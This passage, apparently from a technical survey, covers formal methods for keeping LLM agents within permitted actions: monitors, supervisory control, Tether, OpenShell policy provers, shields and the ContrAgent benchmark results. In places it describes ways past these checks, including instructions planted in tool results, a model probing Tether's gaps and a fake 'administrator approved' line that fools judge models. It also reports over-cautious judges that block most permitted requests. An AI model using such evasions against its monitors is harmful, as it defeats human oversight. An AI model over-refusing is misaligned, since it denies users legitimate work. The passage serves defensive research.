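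A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If one of the agent's next three actions after a refund must be a confirmation, the monitor can halt the agent when it has taken two other actions and is about to take a third. The run then breaks no rule, because it ended before the third action, but the customer still has no confirmation. A one-hour deadline is harder to enforce, because the hour runs out even if the monitor halts the agent.

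The first condition rules out exact enforcement of limits on information flow. An agent has leaked a customer's address if its messages would have differed had the address been different, and checking this means comparing two runs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) enforces a stricter rule that a monitor can check. The system, built for agents that run shell commands, labels files by sensitivity and passes the labels along wherever data might have moved. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether labels the second file as if it contained data from the first, even if the script copied nothing. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it and repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, although the two commands are identical. Because of this caution, Tether sometimes blocks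 harmless actions.

### Holding back and adding actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. In principle, a monitor with both abilities can enforce the confirmation rule. It holds back the refund while the agent carries on, and releases it only once the agent sends the confirmation. The monitor must also leave acceptable runs unchanged, because otherwise a monitor that discarded every action would count as enforcing the rule.

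Holding back actions is awkward for agents because they read the results of their actions. The refund agent can't quote a receipt number until the harness releases the payment that produces it. Insertion is more practical. The harness can send a standard confirmation itself after each successful refund, as long as the message needs no judgement from the model and the mail service accepts it.

Tether shows how suppression can work when the agent needs the results of its actions. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, intercepts outgoing network requests and infers what the command did from its system calls. If the policy permits everything so far, Tether commits the file changes and forwards the requests. If not, it discards them. A shop could treat refunds this way only if its payment service offered a similar trial step.

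### Verdicts on an unfinished session

A monitor that reports at every step needs more verdicts than "satisfied" and "violated", because the agent's next action may change the answer. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent system uses four. The examples below use the previous section's confirmation rule and its simple approval rule, under which one approval covers the whole session.

| Verdict | If the session stopped now | What a continuation could change | Example |
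|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently satisfied | rule kept | nothing | a manager has approved |
| Currently satisfied | rule kept | it could break the rule | no approval and no large refund yet |
| Currently violated | rule broken | it could repair the violation | a refund awaits its confirmation |
| Permanently violated | rule broken | nothing | a large refund went out without approval |

A program can compute the verdict for each state of an automaton before the session starts. It checks whether ending the session in that state would be acceptable, and whether the automaton can still reach a state where the answer is different. Under the approval rule, ending in Waiting is acceptable, but Waiting can lead to Violated, so its verdict is "currently satisfied". Cleared leads only to itself, so its verdict is permanent.

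The confirmation rule never gets a permanent verdict, because the agent can always issue another refund or send a missing confirmation. ContrAgent blocks only permanent violations, so it can't prevent a missing confirmation. Xiao and colleagues prove that the checks during the session and at its end give the same result when the guarantee is a safety property and the contract's assumption holds.

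A designer can recover some of the missing protection by blocking close_case while the verdict is "currently violated". "No case closes with a refund unconfirmed" is a safety property, so a harness can enforce it. That rule doesn't help a customer whose session crashes or stays open.

### Events the harness cannot prevent

The harness can block a tool call, but it can't stop a customer from writing or a payment from settling late. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) builds a theory on this difference by dividing events into *controllable* ones, which a supervisor can disable, and *uncontrollable* ones, which it can't. The supervisor watches events and decides which controllable ones to allow next, but it never forces an event to happen.

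Let *L* be the set of event sequences the system can produce, *K* the sequences the specification permits, including all their beginnings, and *U* the uncontrollable events. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly *K* if and only if

*KU* ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

Here *KU* means a permitted sequence followed by one uncontrollable event. In words, if an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the specification must also permit the resulting sequence.

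Take the rule that the shop never refunds an order twice. The agent calls issue_refund, which the harness can block. Some time later the payment either settles or fails, and the harness controls neither. Write each state as (*pending*, *settled*), counting the payments on one order. The forbidden states are those with two or more settled payments, and the designer works backwards from them:

1. In (1, 1), the pending payment may settle and produce (0, 2), so the system must never enter (1, 1).
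2. In (2, 0), one payment may settle and produce (1, 1), so the system must never enter (2, 0) either.
3. A new refund call leads from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The supervisor therefore disables issue_refund in (1, 0) and (0, 1).
4. In (0, 0), a refund call leads to (1, 0), from which the system can only settle once or return to (0, 0). The supervisor allows it.

If a payment times out, the agent has to wait, because the money may still arrive. Once the payment service reports a definite failure, the case returns to (0, 0) and the agent may try again. A cruder rule of one refund call per order would also prevent double payment, but customers whose refund call failed would be left without their money.

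Ramadge and Wonham showed that a least restrictive supervisor always exists in this setting. The union of two sets of sequences that satisfy the condition also satisfies it, so the union of all such sets inside *K* is the largest one. This supervisor may still be useless, for example if it can prevent double payments only by blocking every payment. The theory therefore adds the requirement that supervisors be *nonblocking*, meaning that the system can always reach a finished state.

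All of this depends on the list of events. A designer who assumed that a timeout meant failure would send the case from (1, 0) back to (0, 0), and the calculated supervisor would permit the retry that causes a second payment.

### What an agent with finite memory can do

*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* asks which behaviour a machine with a finite number of states can carry out. It treats a deterministic agent as a function from a sequence of observations to a sequence of actions, and proves that a finite machine can implement the function exactly when it meets three conditions:

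- It is *length-preserving*, which means that the agent takes one action per observation.
- It is *causal*, so later observations never change earlier actions.
- It has *finite memory*. All possible histories fall into finitely many groups, and two histories in the same group lead to the same actions whatever the agent observes next.

Each group becomes one state of the machine. An agent that does something special at every seventh step needs seven states. An agent that does it whenever the number of requests so far is a perfect square needs infinitely many, because the gaps between squares keep growing.

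A specification usually permits several actions at each point. An agent with finite memory can meet it if at least one function with these three properties stays within the permitted actions after every history. Meeting a specification can take less memory than checking whether other agents meet it. Suppose the shop requires the number of confirmations to equal the number of refunds at the end of the day, with no limit on how many confirmations may be outstanding before then. A monitor for arbitrary agents would need a counter with no upper limit, but an agent that confirms each refund before paying the next needs only two states.

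The same function has to work for every history. Suppose the shop wants the agent's first action to be a label, "refund" or "exchange", that matches the customer's final choice. An agent that always writes "refund" works if the customer chooses a refund, and one that always writes "exchange" works otherwise. So every history has an acceptable answer, which the paper calls *weak enforceability*. But no single agent can follow the rule every time, because it would have to know the customer's choice in advance. The shop would have to let the agent write the label after that choice.

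Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the theorem fits the program around the model better than the model itself.

### Proving that an adjudicator keeps its invariants

Agents that share a resource can break a rule together even when each agent follows the rules it sees. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. Agent A may spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. If both check the budget before either has paid, each finds enough money and pays, and together they spend $105,000. Database researchers call this fault *write skew*.

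In Sterling's architecture, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central adjudicator, the *meta-agent*, handles the proposals one at a time. It computes the state each proposal would produce and checks that state against the invariants in a fixed order. If they all hold, it commits the new state. If one fails, it leaves the current state unchanged and either rejects the proposal or passes it to a person, depending on which invariant failed. The check is an ordinary program and involves no language model.

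If A's proposal arrives first, the budget case runs like this:

| Proposal | Total if approved | Decision | Total afterwards | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spends $45,000 | $45,000 | approve | $45,000 | A's action, approved |
| B spends $60,000 | $105,000 | reject | $45,000 | B's action, rejected, budget invariant failed |

If B's proposal arrives first, B spends $60,000 and the adjudicator rejects A's proposal. The system stays within budget either way, but the order of arrival determines which purchase goes ahead. A company that prefers one purchase over the other needs another rule.

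Sterling proves by induction that the invariants hold in every reachable state. They hold at the start, only the commit step can change the state, and that step accepts only states that have passed every test. The proof treats the models' replies, the tools' results and the order of proposals as arbitrary inputs, so it also covers agents that hallucinate or that an attacker has taken over.

A second theorem is that every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds any, and no entry ever changes. An entry holds the time, the action and the outcome, along with the failed invariant and a message if there was one. In describing the system, Sterling says the log also stores the new state after an approval, but the formal definition of an entry leaves it out. A reviewer can still recover that state by replaying the approved actions from the initial state, because each action has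 a fixed effect.

Sterling designed the architecture for medical billing in Arizona, where an outdated fact can have the same effect as the overspent budget. A patient who has been abstinent for at least 90 days may have three detailed drug tests in 90 days, while a patient in the lowest tier may have only one in seven days. In Sterling's example, a patient has a detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a simpler test finds opioids, which puts the patient in the lowest tier, and the clinic orders another detailed test. A billing agent that still has the old tier on record would treat this test as covered. An adjudicator with access to the clinical, laboratory and billing records together can determine that the programme won't pay for it under the new tier's limit.

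The guarantee has practical limits. Each invariant applies only to the proposed state, so a rule about earlier events, such as prior approval, works only if the state stores those events. In the version with human review, a person who handles an escalated case may commit a change that breaks an invariant, so the theorem holds only if no one does. That version also assumes that all activity stops while the person decides. A language model generated about 90 percent of the appendix that contains the proofs, and Sterling reports catching errors in earlier versions of some proofs. The theorems concern a mathematical model of the software, so Sterling recommends adding a runtime check for the behaviour they rule out.

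### Searching every reachable state

*Model checking*, the kind of exhaustive search that TLC performs on TLA+ specifications, can find faults such as the overspent budget. The checker begins with the start state, tries every possible next step, and repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear.

Suppose there is no adjudicator, and each agent checks the budget and then pays. Each agent is in one of four phases: idle, checked, paid or declined. Two agents therefore have 16 combined states, of which 11 are reachable. In one of these, both agents have paid, and the total is $105,000. A search that tries shorter runs before longer ones finds a shortest path to this state: A checks, B checks, A pays, B pays. If checking and paying are one indivisible step, only five states are reachable, and none exceeds the budget.

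This result is narrower than Sterling's proof, which covers any set of invariants that fits the architecture, because it covers two agents with fixed purchases. Its advantage is that the search requires no insight from the designer, but the number of states grows quickly with each added agent or variable.

A model checker can also handle the confirmation rule, because the model contains every possible run. The checker looks for a run that ends with a refund unconfirmed or loops forever without confirming it. It will usually find one unless the designer assumes that the mail service eventually works.

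The answer is reliable only if the model matches the real system. In the budget example, if the designer modeled checking and paying as one step but the real agents do them separately, the analysis would find no problem even though the system can overspend.

### Asking a solver what a change would permit

Specifications change after an agent starts work, often because the agent needs something its designers didn't foresee. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* is a runtime that keeps agents in sandboxes and checks their network requests. It includes a *policy prover*, which uses formal logic to compare sets of permissions. To find out whether a change grants anything new, it can ask a solver whether any request *x* satisfies

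new(*x*) ∧ ¬old(*x*)

The unknown *x* stands for a request, including the program that sends it, the destination, the method and the path. The solver treats these as variables, so it doesn't have to try every request. It either finds values that make the formula true, which describe a request that only the new rules allow, or shows that there are none. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, links the method to earlier proofs about access rules at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

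NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how an agent can propose a rule after OpenShell denies a request. In its example, the agent asks to write to any file in the documentation folder of one code repository. Compared with a policy that allows no writes, the proposal obviously grants something new, because the agent would have no reason to ask otherwise. A more informative comparison is with an outer boundary that the operator has set:

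proposed(*x*) ∧ ¬boundary(*x*)

If the boundary allows writes to the documentation folder, this formula has no solution and the proposal is within the boundary. If the agent had requested write access to the whole repository, the solver could return a write to a source file as an example of an action outside the boundary. A reviewer can judge that example much faster than a pattern of wildcards.

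Under NVIDIA's instructions, a developer approves or rejects each proposal from outside the sandbox. In a proposed code change from May 2026, zredlined (2026) describes a version that approves a proposal in about a second if the prover reports no new findings and sends all other proposals to a person. In that version, the prover's model of the policy determines which proposals a person sees.

The choice of policy language affects whether the solver can always answer. One reason Raman (2026) gives for adopting Cedar, in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, is that comparing two Cedar policies is *decidable*, which means that a program can settle every such question in finite time. Similar tools can check whether a rewritten rule still means the same as the original. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives the example of an agent tidying up a rule that allows ports 80 and 443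 in production. If the new version reads "production and port 80, or port 443", it also opens port 443 outside production, and a solver can return that case.

These proofs compare permissions but don't cover what a permitted request will do. For example, a write to the documentation folder is within the boundary even if the agent is publishing a password there.

### What the proofs assume

Every proof about an agent relies on some software that nobody has proved correct. Sistla and colleagues list theirs in unusual detail. They write Tether's policies in Lean 4, a language whose proof checker can confirm general statements about them, such as that the agent never accesses the network after reading a sensitive file. The monitor runs the same definitions that the proofs are about, so no translation between the two can introduce an error. The guarantee still relies on the operating system, system-call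 tracing, the temporary file system, the network proxy, and Lean's checker and compiler. It also relies on Tether correctly inferring what each command did. For instance, a command that hands its work to an untraced background program can have effects Tether doesn't follow, so Tether has to block it at that point.

Even if all this software works, the specification may not state what its writers meant. The invariant in the budget example limits only what the agents have already spent. An agent could sign a contract for $500,000 payable next year without breaking it, and the log would correctly show that every invariant held. Sterling places badly specified invariants outside the scope of the theorems and suggests having an expert check them by hand, following a case from start to finish and asking at each step whether the invariants would allow a wrong change.

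Software can help with part of this work. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, in which a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and logs. Automated reasoning then flags rules that conflict and access that goes beyond what the company approved. Staff can also see which recorded calls a proposed change would block. This preview is good for finding rules that are too strict, because legitimate calls stand out on the blocked list. It is less useful for finding missing rules, because the harmful calls they should stop may never have happened.

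A short statement of intent is easier to review than a long policy, which is a practical reason to prove that the policy satisfies the statement. A manager could read and correct "no refund above $100 without approval of that amount" even if the rules implementing it ran to several pages.

### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, few organisations could afford proofs about real software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to the trading firm Jane Street, verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 25 person-years and about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The firm long thought such methods were not worth the cost except in a few special cases, such as hardware design.

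AI is reducing the cost of formal verification. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had a coding agent write 77,700 lines of security software under human supervision, including encryption and secure network protocols. A proof tool confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. Supervising the agent cost between a twentieth and a fortieth of what verification by hand would have. However, the proofs missed several critical defects.

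Making proofs easier to produce helps most when people already agree on what to prove. A crash from a memory error is a fault in almost any program, so engineers can require the same guarantee of many libraries. The refund rule is specific to one shop, and only its staff can say whether a manager who approves a $180 refund also means to allow two payments of $90.

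## Theoretical limits for large, hidden and changing systems

The refund agent is well suited to proofs because it has only five named states and four tools, and the shop's database holds nearly every fact its guards need. Agents that maintain servers or share work with other agents rarely have these advantages. Some of the resulting problems have good engineering solutions, but others force the designer to settle for a different rule.

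### Too many states

Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Each added agent also multiplies the total, so five agents with eight states each have 8⁵ = 32,768 joint states, and six have 262,144. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) call this *state explosion* in *Model Checking*. Listing states one by one can work for systems with about a million states. No method avoids the explosion in every case unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

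State explosion mainly makes it harder to prove things about a specification. The harness that enforces the specification stores only the current state and evaluates the guards for one call, so for 30 facts it stores 30 values. Explicit tables still become impractical, partly because they contain so much repetition. In the coffee robot example from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, most actions don't affect whether anyone wants coffee, but the table has to repeat this for every state. STRIPS-style preconditions and effects avoid this repetition.

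A proof can avoid listing every state by using formulas to describe whole sets of states. The formula "the order is verified" covers half of the 1.07 billion states at once. In *Symbolic model checking*, Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) used this method to handle systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements handled more than 10¹²⁰. The savings depend on how regular the system is. For a circuit that multiplies two numbers, the diagrams that store these formulas grow exponentially with the length of the numbers. Another method searches only for violations within a fixed number of steps. Clarke and colleagues report that it took 69 seconds to find an error 37 steps long in a circuit with 9,510 memory elements. If the search finds nothing, a longer violation may still exist.

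*Abstraction* merges states that differ only in details that don't affect the rule. A designer could replace every refund amount with one of two values, "at most $100" or "above $100". If the simplified model includes every step the real system can take, any rule about all runs that holds in the model also holds in the real system.

A rule can hold in the real system but fail in the model. In this model, a manager approves an amount above $100 and the agent pays an amount above $100, but the model doesn't record whether the two amounts match. The checker therefore reports a possible violation, such as approval for $180 and payment of $1,800. The real guard compares exact amounts and would block that payment, so the alarm is false, but it shows the designer which detail the model lacks. Once the designer adds whether the payment equals the approved amount, the rule holds in the model. Clarke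 and colleagues describe a loop that automates these repairs.

*Composition* means checking each part of a system separately. If the designer can check each of the five agents against an assumption about the others, there are only 40 states to check in total. However, finding suitable assumptions can take as much work as checking the whole system. A designer can sometimes choose a rule that makes the assumptions easy to find. In the earlier example of two agents with a joint budget of $100,000, the designer could give each agent its own limit of $50,000. The joint limit then follows from two separate checks, but neither agent can make a $60,000 purchase, even when the other has spent nothing.

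A counter without an upper limit has infinitely many values, so Xiao and colleagues keep counters outside the automaton, as with the stored amounts described earlier. This keeps the automaton finite. The computation needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the session.

Rules that take little computation to enforce may still be impossible to analyse in advance. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers whether a set of rules can ever block anything. If the rules use two counters that can rise and fall, and can test each for zero, no program can answer this question for every such set of rules, because two such counters can simulate any computer program.

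The question becomes answerable if counters only rise, each rule compares one counter with a constant, and some further restrictions hold. Once a customer has exceeded a cap of five refunds, six refunds and six thousand have the same consequences, so the analysis can treat them as one value. Caps per customer, daily quotas and a ban on sending messages after a user revokes access all fit these restrictions. A shop that wants to analyse its rules should therefore use totals that only rise, where possible, instead of balances that go up and down.

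### Facts the harness cannot see

The earlier rule against double refunds depends on whether the money has left the shop's account, which the harness can't observe when a payment request times out.

A *partially observable Markov decision process* describes this kind of situation. It has states, actions and rewards, and a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. It also has a probability *O*(*z* | *s*′, *a*) of observing *z* afterwards. The decision-maker sees only the observations, so it keeps a *belief* *b*, which gives a probability for each state. After action *a* and observation *z*, the new belief is

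*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*z* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*z* | *b*, *a*)

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the shop estimates a 30 percent chance that the timed-out payment succeeded. It queries the payment service, which returns "no record". The service always returns this for a failed payment, but also returns it for 10 percent of successful ones because its records lag. The chance that the payment succeeded is now 0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1), or about 4 percent. A guard that allowed a retry when this chance was below 5 percent would allow this one, and about 4 in every 100 such retries would pay the customer twice.

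A conservative guard instead permits an action only if the specification permits it in every state the system might be in. If *B* is the set of those states, the permitted actions are

*P*(*B*) = ⋂ₛ∈*B* *P*(*s*)

After the timeout, *B* contains "paid" and "failed". The specification permits an enquiry in both states but a new refund only in "failed", so the harness permits only the enquiry. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), which concerns agents that learn by trial and error, extends this reasoning to rules about reaching a goal while avoiding bad states. It proves that whether an action is permitted under these rules depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is. A program can therefore update *B* from a diagram of possible steps, without probabilities.

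This approach makes state explosion worse, because a system with *n* states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller components to limit the size of these sets, which keeps the calculation manageable.

Conservative guards can also block an action permanently. In the payment example, "no record" does not rule out a successful payment, however often the agent asks. The shop would need either a more informative observation, such as a final failure notice from the bank, or a person with authority to accept the remaining risk.

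### Tools without a list of actions

A specification for issue_refund can refer to its order number and amount, but a command line accepts any text, and that text can start any program. The command "python report.py" does not show what the script does, and running it to find out may cause the damage that the specification should prevent.

Tether's trial runs, described in the previous section, deal with this by checking a command's effects before they become permanent. Tether translates those effects into a sequence of *abstract actions*, of which there are only 11. Six act on files (read, write, create, delete, copy and concatenate), four send or receive data over a network, and one gains administrator privileges. A designer can write permissions for these 11 actions even though the list of possible commands is endless.

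Tether's state consists of the agent's privilege level, a label for the data the agent has seen, and labels for files and network addresses. One set of labels has four levels, from lowest to highest Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and combining two labels gives the higher one. Another set records whether data came from a trusted source. The main actions change the labels as follows.

| Abstract action | Effect on the labels |
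|---|---|
| read a file | the agent's label rises to at least the file's |
| write to a file | the file's label rises to at least the agent's |
| copy a file | the new file gets the old one's label, or its folder's if that is higher; the agent's label stays the same |
| upload a file | none, but the rules can check the labels of both the file and the agent first |

Treating copying and reading differently avoids blocking agents needlessly. If an agent copies a Secret file without displaying it, the model never reads the contents, so the agent can still send harmless messages.

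Sistla and colleagues used the Lean proof checker for two kinds of statement. The first kind concerns the part of Tether that applies the rules. For example, adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial, and a denied action never changes a label. The second kind consists of seven invariants that hold for permitted sequences of any length under the 24 rules in their experiments. For example, an agent that starts without Secret data never sees any, and an agent that has seen Sensitive or untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges. A language model wrote the proofs of these invariants, and Lean checked them.

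The proofs take the abstract actions as given, so the team tested the step that infers them from system calls. They generated chains of file operations with known data flows, carried them out by randomly chosen methods and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had a language model try to get past Tether on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions of Tether as the team fixed the gaps it exposed.

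In their main tests, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks, but also 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent). Most of these false alarms involved edits to protected files that the task had not asked for. Another 17 came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens every file, including secret ones. On the same runs, a language model that reviewed each command caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of the harmless runs. With Tether's rules, the model blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5 percent) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2 percent).

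The perfect score applies only to runs in which Tether could trace every action. It excludes runs with databases or lasting background programs, which Tether can only block. The team also refined its rules by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so the results may be worse on unfamiliar tasks.

Tether's actions would be too coarse for the refund rule because they include the address a command contacts but not the amount in a payment request. The shop could use Tether to block command-line access to the payment service, which would leave issue_refund as the only way to pay.

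### Secrets and the meaning of text

As the earlier example of a leaked address showed, a monitor can't check every requirement from one session. A customer service agent might also leak information indirectly, by replying "I can't discuss that account" when an email address belongs to a customer and "I can't find that account" when it doesn't. Each reply looks harmless, but anyone who compares the two can find out who is a customer. To prevent this, the replies must be the same in any two sessions *π* and *π*′ that differ only in whether the address belongs to a customer. Computer scientists call requirements that relate several traces *hyperproperties*.

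*Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) gives algorithms that compare traces with one another. Two logs are enough to prove a violation of the account rule, but no number of logs can prove that the rule will always hold.

Requirements of the form "for every session there is another session" are harder to check. A shop that investigates suspected fraud might want every session with a suspect to have a counterpart that looks the same from outside but involves no investigation. The log can't show whether this requirement holds, because a missing counterpart could still appear later, and a future session could lack one. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) proves that observation alone can't settle many requirements of this kind.

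A designer can often replace such a requirement with a stricter rule about single sessions, as Tether does with its labels. For example, the shop could require one fixed reply whenever someone who hasn't proved their identity asks about an account. The replies then match in every pair of sessions, and an ordinary monitor can check each reply. But a customer who has mistyped their own address gets no help.

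Other harms are visible in one session, but only to a reader who understands the text. An agent with permission to edit a program could add malicious code to it, and the system calls would look like those of any other edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 percent of runs on one of their benchmarks and 22.1 percent on the other require a judgement about content.

A language model can make that judgement, such as whether a message contains personal data, and supply the answer as a fact for a guard. The rest of the specification works the same way, but its guarantee now depends on how often the model is wrong. Ray shows that the information available to a judge determines the lowest achievable rate of false alarms for each rate of missed violations. Combining judges or adding software around them can't lower that rate unless they get better information.

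In one of Ray's tests, 23 models judged 132 short instructions without context. When Ray set their thresholds to miss at most 5 percent of violations, every model blocked every instruction. Context helped greatly in another test, which used pairs of identical calls. In one call the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as more suspicious in about 97 percent of pairs, counting ties as half. Recording where each instruction came from is therefore worthwhile.

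Attackers can also address the judge directly. When Ray added a short sentence claiming that an administrator had approved the request, the rate of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

### Agents that learn

More training, a new model or a different prompt changes the agent policy. A limit on actions still holds after the change because it applies to the call, regardless of how the agent chose it. If the harness runs an action only when the specification permits it in the current state, every trace is permitted under every agent policy. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, safety stayed at 98 percent under the same contracts but fell from 94 to 45 percent under rules written in the prompt. Usefulness can still fall, because a model that proposes more forbidden calls gets more refusals and may finish fewer tasks.

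A description of observed behaviour covers only the agent policy that produced it, so it can go out of date as soon as the policy changes. Enforcement can make it inaccurate even without any training, because the agent reads each refusal and reacts to it. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically until a call is blocked. After the first refusal, one stops and the other attempts a new violation, so an auditor can't distinguish them using logs from before the harness began blocking calls. In real reruns of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without a check on the agent's calls and five succeeded only with it, though chance differences between runs may explain some of these.

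*Reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, makes the problem acute because the agent policy keeps changing and early attempts are often bad. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, address this with a *shield*, a program that keeps the learner within a safety rule during training and afterwards. Bloem and others had proposed shields for computer systems in general in 2015. The version for learning agents takes five steps to build:

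1. Write the safety rule as an automaton.
2. Write a coarse model of the environment that includes everything that could happen after each action.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses each observation and the agent chooses each action.
4. Find the *winning* states, from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does.
5. In each state, permit exactly those actions that are certain to lead to a winning state.

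In their main example, an agent learns to control the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds 1 or 2 litres a second, while up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. A rule that checked only the current level would allow the valve to open at 94 litres, so the shield has to plan ahead.

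Turning the shield off after training would be dangerous. When a shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, the designer has to choose what reward the agent gets for the unsafe action. Punishing the agent makes the mistake less likely but doesn't guarantee that it disappears. If the unsafe action instead earns the same reward as its safe replacement, the agent never learns to avoid it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield running in both cases. In all their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and they often learned faster.

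### When the environment changes

A shield depends on the model of the environment, though not on how the agent learns. Suppose a new pump adds 3 litres a second to the tank. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. A second later the tank holds 96 litres, which is impossible under the old model. Closing the valve now would break the three-second rule, but leaving it open for two more seconds would make the tank overflow.

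The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that match the model. In the game, any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent, because the shield is not required to work in environments that its designers ruled out. For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues merge all such departures into one state from which the agent can never lose, so a shield built exactly this way would permit every action from then on. A designer should therefore treat a departure from the model as an alarm and switch to a cautious fallback, such as stopping the agent and calling a person.

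Some changes to a system don't invalidate its guards. According to *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020), the winning region doesn't depend on the probabilities in the model. A conservative guard against double payment therefore remains valid if payment requests begin to time out 20 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, but a guard with a 5 percent threshold would need new estimates. Both guards would fail if the payment service began to complete payments it had already reported as failed, because the model contains no such step.

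The assumptions in Xiao and colleagues' contracts can detect some changes of this kind, but only if somebody has written down the relevant fact. For example, an update might make the payment service read amounts in the order's currency. The refund guard would still compare the number with 100, but would now allow a refund of £100, which is worth more than $100. The shop would notice only if one of its assumptions required every receipt to be in dollars.

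## Experiments on keeping agents within permitted actions

Experiments on enforcement need to measure both how often an agent finishes tasks that the rules permit and how often it avoids actions that they forbid, because an agent could avoid every forbidden action by refusing every request. Several groups have placed a specification between a language model and its tools and measured both, mostly in simulated customer service.

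### Prompts, judges and compiled contracts

The SOPBench benchmark covers seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each task has a starting database, a set of constraints and a label that records whether those constraints permit the customer's request. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent, their system for enforcing assume-guarantee contracts, on 40 tasks per setting with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the results below, success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that it did not carry out.

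| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| Compiled contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The second model scored high on safety by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In the hotel, it let the agent complete only 15 percent of permitted requests. Rules in the prompt also made the agent too cautious, and it completed 30 percent of them. With contracts, the agent scored 100 percent on both measures in the hotel, while the agent with no rules carried out every forbidden request.

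On tasks with one or two constraints, prompting and contracts both scored 100 percent on safety, but prompting had the higher success rate, at 87 percent against 78 percent. A shop with two simple rules and a capable model might therefore gain little from contracts. On tasks with ten or more constraints, prompting fell to 18 percent success and 84 percent safety, while contracts scored 100 percent on both. The choice of model also matters, because the weaker model mentioned earlier often failed to follow rules in its prompt, and with contracts it completed only 68 percent of permitted requests.

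The experiment did not test rules in the prompt together with contracts on the tools, which might have worked better than contracts alone. In the healthcare setting, contracts lowered success from 90 to 83 percent because the agent did not try again after receiving a message that its call was blocked. An agent given the rules in advance might have made fewer calls that needed blocking.

Xiao and colleagues also applied the same contracts to recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. For 19 of the models, the contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of safe runs. But they missed about a quarter of 5,435 unsafe runs. To test whether misread facts caused the misses, the researchers supplied the correct value of the most influential fact, whether the agent's main action had succeeded. Detection rose only from 75.1 to 75.4 percent, so most of the misses came from rules that the contracts didn't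 cover. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the contracts caught 55 percent of 95 unsafe runs. The 98 percent safety score from the live test may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

The three authors developed ContrAgent from open-source software made by Sponsio Labs, where two of them work. They have published their code, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### Instructions planted in tool results

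An agent can also break rules because an attacker hid instructions in something it reads. The benchmark AgentDojo tests this by placing such instructions in emails, calendar entries and search results. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs from 22 models and checked each tool call just before the point where it originally ran.

The contracts block a call with outside effects, such as sending an email, if the call's target appeared in a tool's output, the user had not mentioned it, and it is not on the task's list of legitimate targets. With the contracts in place, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0 to 5.3 percent, and they wrongly blocked 0.8 percent of harmless runs.

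The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solution for each task, which a deployed agent would not have. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a receipt to the address in a customer's last email. That address appears only in a tool's output, as an attacker's address would. In the replay, the reference solution would list the address as legitimate, so the contract would allow the email. A real shop would need another way to recognise the address, such as its customer database, and would probably see more false alarms or more missed attacks than in the replay.

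Xiao and colleagues also built contracts from the recorded attacks, using details such as the attackers' addresses. These contracts lowered the attack success rate to 1.7 percent, but the researchers tested them on the same attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the contracts would work against new ones.

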